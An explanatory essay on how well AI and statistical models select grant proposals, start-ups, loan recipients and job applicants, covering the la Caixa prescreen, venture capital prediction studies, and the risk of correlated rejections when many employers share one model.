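Replacing the third reviewer with the AI would keep about half of what that reviewer adds. A current model would probably do better, since Gemma 3 27B is small and old and was given only two sections of each application. Agreement between Gemma and the members of the final funding panels was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. But the panel members had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which would tend to make them agree with each other.

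Agreement with reviewers is a weak criterion, because it counts any prejudice they share as accuracy. Sandström and Thelwall tested language models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. In a 1997 study of that competition, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be much more productive than men to get the same score.

The models did about as well with only a title and summary as with the full proposal, so Sandström and Thelwall describe the models' scores as guesses based on patterns. A model guessing this way might recognise a popular topic but could hardly notice a flaw in the method. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to notice flaws more directly in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, by planting 42 faults in six UK engineering proposals. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the AI's comments included some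 useful suggestions but were not good enough to replace human reviewers.

AI reviews are cheap, however. In a test described in Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, AI was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying which of more than 200 applications had won funding. The AI cost about $200, and the reviewers cost about $3,000.

### Rejecting only the weakest

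A screen that is too inaccurate to choose winners might still be useful for removing proposals with little chance. The number of good proposals it also removes depends heavily on the funder's cut-off. Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals, scores follow a bell curve, and the AI has a validity of 0.38. If the AI rejects the bottom fifth, it will reject about five of the best 100 proposals, compared with about 24 if it rejects the bottom half.

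Some screens do much worse. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, cites a national funding programme in India where automated screening risked excluding promising proposals. The selection committee had chosen about 323 of 959 proposals. A language model would have rejected 175 of those (54%), and a simpler method that looked for keywords linked to the call's priorities would have rejected 68. Thelwall and colleagues note that the researchers did not name the language model or explain their methods in detail, so a better model or better instructions might have helped. But a funder that bought such a screen without testing it on past decisions would not know that it was rejecting more than half of the proposals its committee would have chosen.

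### The la Caixa screen

The "la Caixa" Foundation uses its AI screen in a biomedical programme that offers researchers in Spain and Portugal up to €1 million over three years. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who include foundation staff and the screen's developers, explain how it works in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

The developers took three language models built for biomedical text and trained them on the full text of earlier proposals and the reviewers' scores. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class meant a predicted score below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8. The screen flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

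Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest. Otherwise the foundation rejects it. The models only measure how closely a text resembles earlier ones that scored well or badly. They can show which section lowered a proposal's rating, but not what is wrong with it.

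#### The shadow run

In 2022 the foundation tried the screen in a *shadow experiment*, in which AI judges real proposals without affecting any awards. All 546 proposals went through normal peer review, so the foundation could see which winning proposals the screen would have rejected. This removes part of the selective labels problem, but the foundation still couldn't tell whether the proposals that peer review rejected would have produced good research.

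The screen would have rejected 86 proposals, one of which won a grant. The programme funds roughly 5% of applications, so rejecting 86 at random would have lost about four winners. The screen did better than chance, but both human checkers had wrongly confirmed the rejection of the winning proposal.

The foundation had also mixed 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged in with the flagged ones, and had told the checkers so. One of the 13 later won a grant, but both checkers had wanted to reject it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe both winners as very different from what usually succeeds in the programme.

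The foundation began using the screen for real in 2023. The table adds the foundation's results for that year and the 2025 figures that Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* quotes from *Nature*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Restored by people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (shadow) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The checkers restored between a quarter and two-fifths of the flagged proposals, so they did not simply accept the models' suggestions. But of the 65 proposals they restored in the first two rounds, only one reached interviews, and none won a grant. About 80 proposals reach interviews in each round, so about ten of 65 average proposals would have done so.

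The models therefore seem good at finding proposals that reviewers will score badly, which is what their developers trained them to do. None of the proposals that the checkers restored won funding. The checkers may have chosen proposals with interesting but poorly worked-out ideas, which reviewers then marked down for the same faults the models had detected.

#### What the 2025 figures leave open

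In 2025, reviewers assessed 638 proposals, including the 46 that the checkers had restored, and the foundation funded 34. The figures do not include how many of those 46 won grants. If they succeeded at the same rate as the others, two or three won grants, which would be a strong sign that the models were also flagging good work. If none won, the result would match the earlier rounds.

Even that would not show whether the 76 rejected proposals included any potential winners. If they were as good as the 638, about four would have won. The foundation could find out by sending a random sample of them to peer review without telling the reviewers. A full review takes three experts, so the 76 rejections saved 228 reviews, about 11% of the total. Reviewing a sample of 20 would add back 60. If four of the 76 were potential winners, the sample would have about a 71% chance of including at least one.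 The chance that three such samples in successive years would all miss is about 2%. Comparing the sampled proposals' scores with everyone else's would give an answer sooner, because every score is informative and wins are rare.

The financial saving is also modest. Selection costs about 3% of the programme's budget, or roughly €1,500 per proposal in 2023. At that rate, the 63 rejections that year saved less than €100,000, before subtracting the cost of the screen and the checkers. A single grant can be ten times that amount. The foundation mainly wants to stop sending reviewers immature proposals, since reviewers who get too many may refuse to help again.

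#### Problems the checkers raised

After the shadow run, the checkers told the foundation that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal might bias them against it (automation bias). They discussed hiding the flags, but the foundation replied that the checkers would then have to review every proposal in full, which would defeat the purpose of using the algorithm. It preferred to remind them that restoring a weak proposal does much less harm than rejecting a good one.

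When Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote their account, they considered the lack of an appeal process for applicants a major concern because the checkers read quickly and have an incentive to agree with the models. Ordinary peer review offered no appeal either, but it has three experts read the whole proposal.

Retraining could also make the models' mistakes permanent. The foundation plans to update the models every year, but proposals rejected by the screen have no review scores. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to treat them as examples of the bottom class. If the models and checkers wrongly reject an unusual proposal one year, the models will learn to reject similar ones the next. Having reviewers score a random sample of rejected proposals would help prevent this.

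### A screen without a human check

In summer 2026 CRANE, a UK cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports, invited proposals for pilot projects worth up to £50,000 each. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in the initial assessment, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would decide the final ranking.

In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals in a UKRI-funded call before anyone read them. Applicants could easily have understood the call document to mean that a person would at least look at every proposal. After academics protested, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

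Thelwall and colleagues think funders might accept an AI's decision on its own in some cases, including small grants, where a careful expert review can cost too much relative to the award. But CRANE's cut-off removed a far larger share of proposals than la Caixa's, which removed about a tenth in 2025. An AI with a validity of 0.38 that rejects half of all proposals will reject about a quarter of the best tenth. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate, and CRANE can use the second review to find out, provided that the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected.

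### Unusual ideas

*Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025), an opinion article, argues that the present funding system favours senior researchers and sidelines newcomers and original ideas, and that giving AI a larger role could disrupt it. A model that is not given applicants' names cannot directly favour famous applicants, and la Caixa's models use no personal information.

Such models learn what a good proposal looks like from past reviews, which can count against new ideas. La Caixa warned its checkers that the models might flag a proposal for being too innovative, and the winner that its screen would have eliminated was unusual. Thelwall and colleagues note that experts might immediately see the need to study a new virus, while a model trained on older material might not.

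Human reviewers can be conservative as well. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes a study of proposals and awards at two funding agencies. Proposals with more AI involvement were less distinctive and closer to recently funded work. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they were also more likely to win funding. The NIH has banned reviewers from using generative AI since 2023, so people presumably made most of those choices. The researchers can only speculate about why these proposals did better. Reviewers may prefer familiar ideas, or AI may help applicants write more clearly.

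The two tendencies could reinforce each other. Rees, who led the study of 12 funders, warns that if AI agents both write and review proposals, the system will measure how well a proposal fits what funders have supported before (*New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, Times Higher Education).

In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) describe another source of conservatism. They imagine one researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers, and another who wants to study a popular English-language system. The second already has data and early results, so a panel can reasonably call that project more feasible. But if panels always choose on those grounds, nobody will collect the data for the smaller language. A more accurate AI would not help, because the second proposal really is more feasible. Trattner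 and LaRosa want funders to support worthwhile questions even when researchers can't yet write a competitive application.

### Finding more reviewers, or needing fewer

Funders can also deal with the shortage of reviewers without AI. UKRI has tried *distributed peer review*, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. It cut the time from deadline to decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. Every new application brings a new reviewer, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. Applicants might mark down their rivals, though, and those who use AI to write their proposals may also use it to write their reviews.

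UKRI plans to test initial triage as well. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project UKRI has funded to try AI in four roles: rejecting weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the reviewers' opinions, and scoring separate criteria such as originality. Thelwall and colleagues' study is mainly relevant to the first two.

Some of la Caixa's checkers suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the screen. The foundation refused, because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature and it relies on interviews to find the best. A lottery makes more sense for proposals that reviewers have already scored about equally. Sandström and Thelwall suggest using AI scores to break such ties instead. On average, that would probably pick proposals that reviewers like slightly better. But it would disadvantage the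 same kinds of unusual proposal every year, while a lottery would give them the same chance as any other.

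## Can models choose start-ups and loans better than investors?

Investors have a clearer criterion than research funders because they can measure success in money. Investors in young companies include *venture capitalists*, who invest other people's money through a fund, and *business angels*, who invest their own. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) surveyed 885 venture capitalists, who considered choosing companies more important to their success than finding them or helping them afterwards. The average firm looks at about 200 companies and invests in four.

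### Why the more accurate picker can earn less

More than half of venture investments lose money, and a few produce most of the return. Suppose ten companies each need €1 million. Six will fail and return nothing, three will return €2 million each, and one will return €30 million. Two investors choose four companies each.

| | Cautious investor | Bold investor |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | The three €2 million companies and one failure | The €30 million company and three failures |
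| Companies judged correctly, out of ten | 8 | 4 |
| Gets back from €4 million | €6 million | €30 million |

The cautious investor is right about twice as many companies but gets back only a fifth as much money. Buying all ten companies would return 3.6 times the money invested, and choosing among them at random would return the same on average. The cautious investor gets back 1.5 times, which is less than either.

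Real portfolios can be almost as lopsided. For *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, Jang and Kaplan (2025) obtained the records of a small Chicago venture capital firm. By December 2022, 89 of its investments were worth, on average, about three times their cost. A buyer had acquired one of the companies for nearly 70 times what the firm paid. If the firm invested the same amount in each company, that one accounts for about a quarter of the total value.

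Skill is hard to recognise when huge successes are rare. If one company in 100 is a huge success, an investor who picks 40 at random has a 33% chance of owning at least one. An investor who is twice as good at finding them has a 55% chance. At four investments a year, it takes ten years to make 40, and the results are still weak evidence of who is better. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) found that 5% of US venture capitalists generate 90% of the profits, but luck would also concentrate profits to some extent.

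A model trained to avoid failures may behave like a cautious investor. A 2023 study by Bonelli found that venture capital firms that rely on data are better at avoiding start-ups that fail, but less likely to pick the biggest winners.

### An algorithm against 255 angels

*It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (Blohm, Antretter and colleagues, 2020) compared an algorithm with 255 angel investors who had each made at least three investments through a large European platform. The angels had funded 51 of the 623 start-ups that had pitched there. The researchers trained the algorithm on the other 572 to predict how long a company would survive, using facts such as its starting capital, its founders' careers and its tweets. The algorithm then chose portfolios from the 51 funded start-ups.

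| Investor | Average annual return |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 7.3% |
| All angels | 2.6% |
| Inexperienced angels | 0.3% |
| Experienced angels | 5.2% |
| Experienced angels with low scores for all three biases | 22.8% |

The three biases were a preference for companies in the angel's own country, overconfidence and fear of losses. Blohm and colleagues inferred them from each angel's investments. For example, they treated an unusually large bet as a sign of overconfidence and a preference for more established companies as a sign of fear of losses. Experienced angels who scored high on all three biases earned only 2.9%, so experience alone was not enough to beat the algorithm.

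The algorithm chose only among companies that at least one angel investor had already funded, so the angels had done part of the selection. The returns are also mostly unrealized, based on valuations that the platform's staff update twice a year. An algorithm that selects companies likely to survive can do well on such valuations and still miss a company that later sells for 70 times its earlier price.

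Blohm and colleagues report that differences as large as most of these would almost never arise by chance. But their 32,500 simulated comparisons all drew on the same 51 companies, so a few lucky ones could explain much of the result. The group with the 22.8% return is probably small too. Splitting 255 people in half by experience and again by each of three unrelated biases would leave about 16. Those angels may have known how to control their biases or just happened to buy the right early-stage companies in moderate amounts.

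### Predictably bad investments

Diag Davenport, then a doctoral student at Chicago, asked an easier question, whether investors could have known that some of their choices were bad. Davenport used PitchBook, a commercial database, to study start-ups that had been through one of the top 100 accelerators and incubators, programmes that train and support new companies. According to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, Davenport trained a model on data from 2009–2013 and tested it on data from 2014–2016. The data covered 16,054 start-ups in all.

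About half of the venture capital investments were predictably bad, meaning that their predicted return was lower than that of readily available alternatives. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), the cost was ten percentage points of return, or more than $900 million on over $9 billion invested. LeCompte describes the alternative as a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

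This comparison avoids the selective labels problem. Davenport only removed companies from portfolios and added none that investors had turned down, so every company had a known outcome. The comparison also measures returns rather than how often the model was right, so a model that removed the biggest winners would have scored poorly.

Davenport suggests that investors rely too much on founders' backgrounds. In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, Davenport describes investors who insist that they have to be in the room to see the passion in a founder's eyes, and that no algorithm could detect it. Investors who already earn good returns have little reason to doubt this, because they never see what they could have earned.

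### Founders who resemble past winners

*Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) uses a French government survey of 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010, along with tax records that show how each company did, including those without venture capital. Lyonnet and Stern trained a model on the companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006 to predict revenue after five years from over 100 facts about the founder and the business. They tested it on 37,353 companies founded in 2010, of which 120 had venture capital.

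The model's top 120 companies did far better than the 120 with venture capital. Their average revenue was 6.05 on a logarithmic scale that counts failed companies as zero, compared with 2.82 for the companies with venture capital and 2.43 for all new companies. But this average gives little extra weight to huge successes. Raising one company's revenue from €1 million to €100 million adds 4.6 points to its score, about as much as replacing a failed company with one that takes in €100,000.

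Lyonnet and Stern therefore also estimated investment returns, valuing each company at its revenue times the typical price-to-revenue ratio in its industry. Dropping the half of the investors' companies with the worst predictions would have raised their return by 40%. Investing only in companies with the top 1% of predictions would have nearly tripled it. Restricting the model to the same industries and places as the investors' own companies reduced the gain to 50%. These estimates still give a company that could dominate its market the same value as any other in its industry with the same revenue.

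The results are less impressive for *exits*, when a company is sold or goes public and its investors get their money. A model trained to predict exits found only as many as the investors did. In the 2022 version, *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI*, the model's list had 11 exits and the investors' had four, but the model's list was also more than 50% longer. Comparing exits favours the investors because they help to arrange them.

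#### Exaggerating a real pattern

The model and the investors also chose different kinds of founder.

| Share of companies with | All new companies | Venture capital | Model's top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A female founder | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| A founder from an elite school | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| A base in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |

These shares don't prove that investors made a mistake, because the groups may differ in their prospects. To test whether investors did, Lyonnet and Stern first predicted each company's chance of an exit from everything they knew about it, then made a second prediction from one characteristic alone, such as the founder's gender. If investors give that characteristic the right weight, the second prediction should add nothing to the first in explaining which companies they fund, because the first already takes the characteristic into account.

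Investors gave too much weight to several characteristics. Relative to the average funding rate, they were 1.4 times as likely to fund men as the exit predictions justified, about twice as likely to fund companies in Paris, and three times as likely to fund graduates of elite schools. They gave about the right weight to age and nationality.

Lyonnet and Stern think investors judge founders by how closely they resemble past winners. Suppose 600 of 10,000 founders went to elite schools, including 12 of the 100 most successful. An elite graduate then has a 2% chance of reaching the top 100, compared with 0.9% for anyone else. The stereotype is partly true, but 88 of the top 100 went to other schools, and an investor who remembers the 12 successful elite graduates will easily overestimate the next one's chances.

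### What one firm's records add

Jang and Kaplan call both studies suggestive but incomplete. PitchBook describes companies as they are now, not as they were when investors considered them. If a profile in Davenport's data included a respected manager who joined after the company became successful, the model would seem to predict a success that had already happened.

Lyonnet and Stern's data do not show which companies investors considered. Suppose investors ignore education, but elite graduates ask for venture capital three times as often as other equally promising founders. They will then receive it three times as often, and the method will count this as investor bias. Lyonnet and Stern partly address this problem by restricting the model to founders who resembled the funded ones in their finances, industry and growth plans. Its choices still did better than the investors', and these founders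 named raising outside money as their main obstacle. But more than half had bank loans, and some may not have wanted to give up part of their company.

Jang and Kaplan's data cover all 8,815 companies that the Chicago firm considered between 2015 and 2021. The firm analysed 366 of them in depth and invested in 114. The table leaves out companies that the firm rejected because of their location or because they were too far along in their development.

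| | Companies | Later raised at least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without analysis | 5,041 | 24% | 7% | 3% | 56% |
| Analysed, then rejected | 244 | 61% | 15% | 5% | 32% |
| Funded | 114 | 88% | 32% | 13% | 26% |

The firm could evidently tell stronger companies from weaker ones, both at first glance and after analysis. It rarely gave its companies operational help, so such help is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the amount a company raises partly reflects other investors' opinions, and those investors may share the firm's tastes. The amount raised is also an imperfect measure of return, since the company that returned nearly 70 times the firm's money had raised less than $1 million.

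The firm scored each company it analysed on its team, market, product and prospects of a sale or further funding. Companies with high team scores were more likely to raise $1 million but no more likely to raise $10 million or to survive. The product score predicted which companies raised the larger amounts. The team score included the founders' passion, which Davenport's investors claim to see in person. Investors who rely on it may therefore be better at picking founders who can win over the next investor than founders who will build a large company.

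Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm probably gave the team too much weight, which agrees with the two machine-learning studies. The evidence for their conclusion is weaker than it looks, because after they adjusted for industry and date, the product score clearly predicted which companies the firm funded but the team score no longer did.

A simple rule would have done slightly better than the firm's partners. Companies that scored in the top two-fifths on both product and market were a little more likely to raise $10 million than the ones the firm chose. The rule used the partners' own scores, much as the formula in Dawes's cancer example used features that doctors had recorded. But Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations after the outcomes were known, which tends to make the best combination look better than it is.

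### Access, help and price

An investor also has to hear about a company and persuade it to accept the money, since the best founders can choose whose money to take. In Jang and Kaplan's data, half of the companies that other investors referred to the firm raised at least $1 million, compared with 28% of those the firm found itself and 29% of those that came to it in other ways. A model that ranks companies in a database doesn't provide such contacts.

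Start-ups may choose an investor for help as well as money. If a good investor improves the companies it backs, someone who copies its choices will not get the same results. But an investor's help can also harm a company. NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value* describes a study of nearly 750,000 US start-ups, in which a few top accelerators improved results but most left companies worse off than if they had never joined. Lyonnet and Stern have to assume that venture capital would not have badly damaged the companies their model chose. That is probably true for most investors.

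Investors' returns also depend on the price they pay. The companies that the Chicago firm rejected as too expensive were more likely than others to raise $10 million later, so high prices sometimes reflected real promise. Lyonnet and Stern calculate that their model's picks would lose their advantage only if investors had to accept worse terms than in about 92% of French deals. But nobody else in that market was using the model. If many investors did, they would bid up the price of the companies it ranked highest.

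Founders would also adapt to a model's criteria. The most important predictor in Blohm and colleagues' algorithm was the amount of negative emotion in a company's early tweets, which any founder who knew this could quickly change.

### Can language models judge founders?

A language model can read a founder's whole career history instead of a fixed list of facts. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models pick successful founders from 9,000 anonymised profiles. It ranks the models by F0.5, which combines *precision*, the share of a model's picks who succeed, with *recall*, the share of successful founders it picks, and gives precision more weight. *VCBench* estimates that 1.9% of founders in the market succeed by its definition. The founders picked by the start-up programme Y Combinator succeed at 1.7 times that rate, and those picked by leading venture capital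 firms at 2.9 times. DeepSeek-V3's precision was more than six times the baseline, and GPT-4o had the highest F0.5. Most of the nine models tested beat the investors' multiples, and all nine are now well behind the best models.

These are real outcomes, unlike the experts' ratings in the MIT Solve experiment. But precision and F0.5 treat every success alike. A model can achieve high precision by choosing a few obvious candidates. Its F0.5 score drops when it misses winners, but missing the one company whose returns would pay for all the other investments lowers the score no more than missing any other winner.

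A model may also recognise the founders. Its training data probably covered the most successful ones, and a distinctive career can identify someone whose name is missing. The benchmark uses less specific profiles, which reportedly cut the risk of identification by more than 90%. Even a little recognition could matter, because most famous founders are successful. Suppose one founder in ten succeeds and a model picks 100. If it recognises 20 successful founders and chooses the other 80 at random, about 28 of its picks will succeed. That is nearly three times the base rate, without any skill at judging founders it doesn't recognise.

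Even with anonymous profiles, a model can benefit from hindsight about industries. A model trained in 2024 has data on which industries boomed in the previous decade, so it can favour founders who entered them early without identifying the founders. Investors at the time had to guess which industries would boom. A fairer test would record a model's predictions about new companies today and later compare them with the results, although the model would be long out of date by then.

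### What lenders' discretion added

Lenders learn the results of their decisions sooner than venture capitalists do. A lender making one-year business loans can see hundreds of repayments and defaults while a venture capitalist waits for one exit. The most a lender can earn is the interest. Suppose a €100,000 loan earns €8,000 if the borrower repays and loses €60,000 if not. The lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above about 12%, and one avoided default pays for turning away seven good borrowers. Lending has no equivalent of the €30 million company, so a model that predicts defaults well can do most of the lender's selection work.

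In *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment to test whether lenders could improve on a machine's credit recommendations. They gave a randomly chosen group of lenders a slider to adjust the recommendations, and gave the others no slider. The lenders' discretion improved on the machine's recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite among managers who overruled a job test, but the lending experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of discretion itself because lenders were randomly assigned to have it.

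The difference is plausible because a lender may know that a borrower has started paying suppliers late before any database records it, and learns within months whether acting on that information was right. The hiring managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A slider also lets someone make a small correction for a small piece of information, whereas a manager has to hire or reject.

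Like lenders, start-up investors can have private information. They may learn from a call that a customer is about to cancel its contract, or from a test that the product doesn't work. It makes sense to let facts like these change a model's ranking. There is much less reason to let an impression of the founder change it, because investors already seem to overrate founders and wait years to find out whether they were right.

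A venture capital firm can test its partners' judgment better than most employers can, because it can follow the companies it turned down. If it recorded a model's score and a partner's score for each company before deciding, it could use Alur and colleagues' method to test whether the partner knows something the model doesn't. It would learn about failures and early funding within a few years. It would need far longer to learn whether the partner can spot the rare company that earns most of the return, and one firm may never see enough of these companies to know.

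## What changes when many selectors use the same model?

Investors who rely on the same model bid against each other for the same companies. Employers that share a model compete for the same top-ranked applicants and reject the same low-ranked ones. A model can therefore be the best choice for each employer and still leave applicants, or even the employers as a group, worse off.

### One mistake, repeated

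Suppose a good applicant applies to four employers, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, all four reject the applicant 0.3⁴ of the time, or 0.8%. If they run the same model on the same file, they all make the same mistake, so all four reject the applicant 30% of the time. The table adds some cases where the errors are partly correlated, assuming they follow bell curves.

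| Correlation between the employers' errors | Chance that all four reject a good applicant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 1 | 30% |

Suppose good applicants apply to four employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, about three-quarters of these applicants get at least one wrongful rejection, but hardly any get four. If the errors are identical, 70% get none and 30% get four. No employer can see this difference in its own records, because its error rate is 30% either way.

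### Why a better tool can leave every employer worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a model can also hurt employers. In its theoretical example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from a vendor, which gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it.

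The firm that chooses first gains from using the vendor's more accurate ranking. But if both firms use that ranking, the second firm has to take the candidate ranked second. Its own recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently and might have preferred someone better.

The table works through a hypothetical case with three applicants, who are worth 200, 100 and nothing to either firm. The recruiters rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the software does so 60% of the time. (The errors follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings.)

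| | Average value of firm 1's hire | Average value of firm 2's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 124.1 | 124.1 |
| Only firm 1 uses the software | 127.7 | 122.9 |
| Both use the software | 123.6 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the software, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up with slightly worse hires than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, this can happen no matter how good the recruiters are.

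The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it occurs only if the software ranks the best applicant first about 59% to 61% of the time. If the software is more accurate than that, both firms gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

### Four million applications to one vendor

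Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics' records to test whether shared software shuts out the same people. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics trained its models by comparing the game results of at least 50 of a client's current employees with those of random people in its database. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so different models scored a person on much the same evidence. Some employers shared a model, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score at both.

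#### A baseline for chance

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance even if the decisions for each position were independent, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many. Someone who applied to three positions with rejection rates of 30%, 40% and 50% would have a 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%, chance of being rejected from all three.

The actual rate was higher than this baseline for any number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with about 3% if decisions were independent and each position rejected people at pymetrics' average rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with about 0.02%. The exact baselines depend on which positions people chose. The 4% figure comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendations. Most people (84%) applied just once.

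For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

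The comparison can't establish that, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and competent employers will tend to reject the same weak ones even if they share nothing. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are weak and have a 64% chance. The average is 42%, so the baseline rate of rejection by all four employers is about 3%. But four independent employers would all reject 8.5% of these people, nearly all of them weak. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the people who failed everywhere deserved better.

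Pymetrics didn't shut anyone out completely either. When it ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people usually apply for far fewer jobs. In a simulation of more realistic searches, applicants had to try 25 positions to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

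#### How pooled figures hide adverse impact

*Adverse impact* is a markedly lower selection rate for one group. Bommasani and colleagues counted it when a group's rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold.

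The results for individual positions were worse. About 11% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. About 5% had adverse impact against Asian applicants, and those received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

A hypothetical vendor with two clients shows how both results can be true.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
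|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse job | 180 of 300 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 0.91 |

The equal treatment at the warehouse dilutes the gap at the finance firm, but it does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) interviews the researchers and quotes a slightly different explanation, in which a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so the two biases cancel out. Dilution probably matters more than cancellation in the pymetrics data, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants.

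If every racial group had been recommended at the top group's rate in the flagged positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed. The true numbers are probably higher, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race.

Adverse impact does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law. As Brookings explains, the employer can defend a test that serves a justified business purpose, but is still liable if another procedure would have served that purpose with less disparity. To know its legal position, an employer needs figures for its own jobs, which a vendor's pooled audit does not contain.

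Bommasani and colleagues also don't know whom the employers hired, and a recommendation was not always final. Pymetrics' models scored how applicants played games, so they may behave quite differently from the language models that many employers now use to read résumés.

### Language models also make the same mistakes

Buying from different vendors may not avoid the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors resembled each other, even when different companies had made them. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees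 at random. But all the firms had the same job description, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten newer open models from different companies. They compared each finished model with its base version, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. The models chose between two applicants at a time for jobs in 76 occupations. The finished models were better at picking people whose skills and experience matched the vacancy, which probably explains much of their agreement. But the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% with the base versions to 17.3% with the finished models.

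The finished models also shared a new bias against older applicants, whom they were 3.6% less likely to choose than the base versions were. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on their age, race and gender. An older applicant rejected by one company's model may therefore gain little by applying to an employer that uses a model from another company.

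### The number of jobs stays the same

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that these worries are exaggerated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a model, though sharing one changes which ten. Employers that share a ranking can't all hire the same person, so once the first has hired its favourite, the next hires the runner-up, and so on down the list.

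This is a good reply to the claim that shared models raise unemployment. It is less convincing when employers reject everyone below a fixed score, as many of pymetrics' clients did in effect, because those employers may not lower the cut-off when their first choices take other jobs. It also doesn't address the harm to a good applicant who is rejected by mistake, particularly if the same person is rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. But pymetrics' game results stayed fixed for most of a year.

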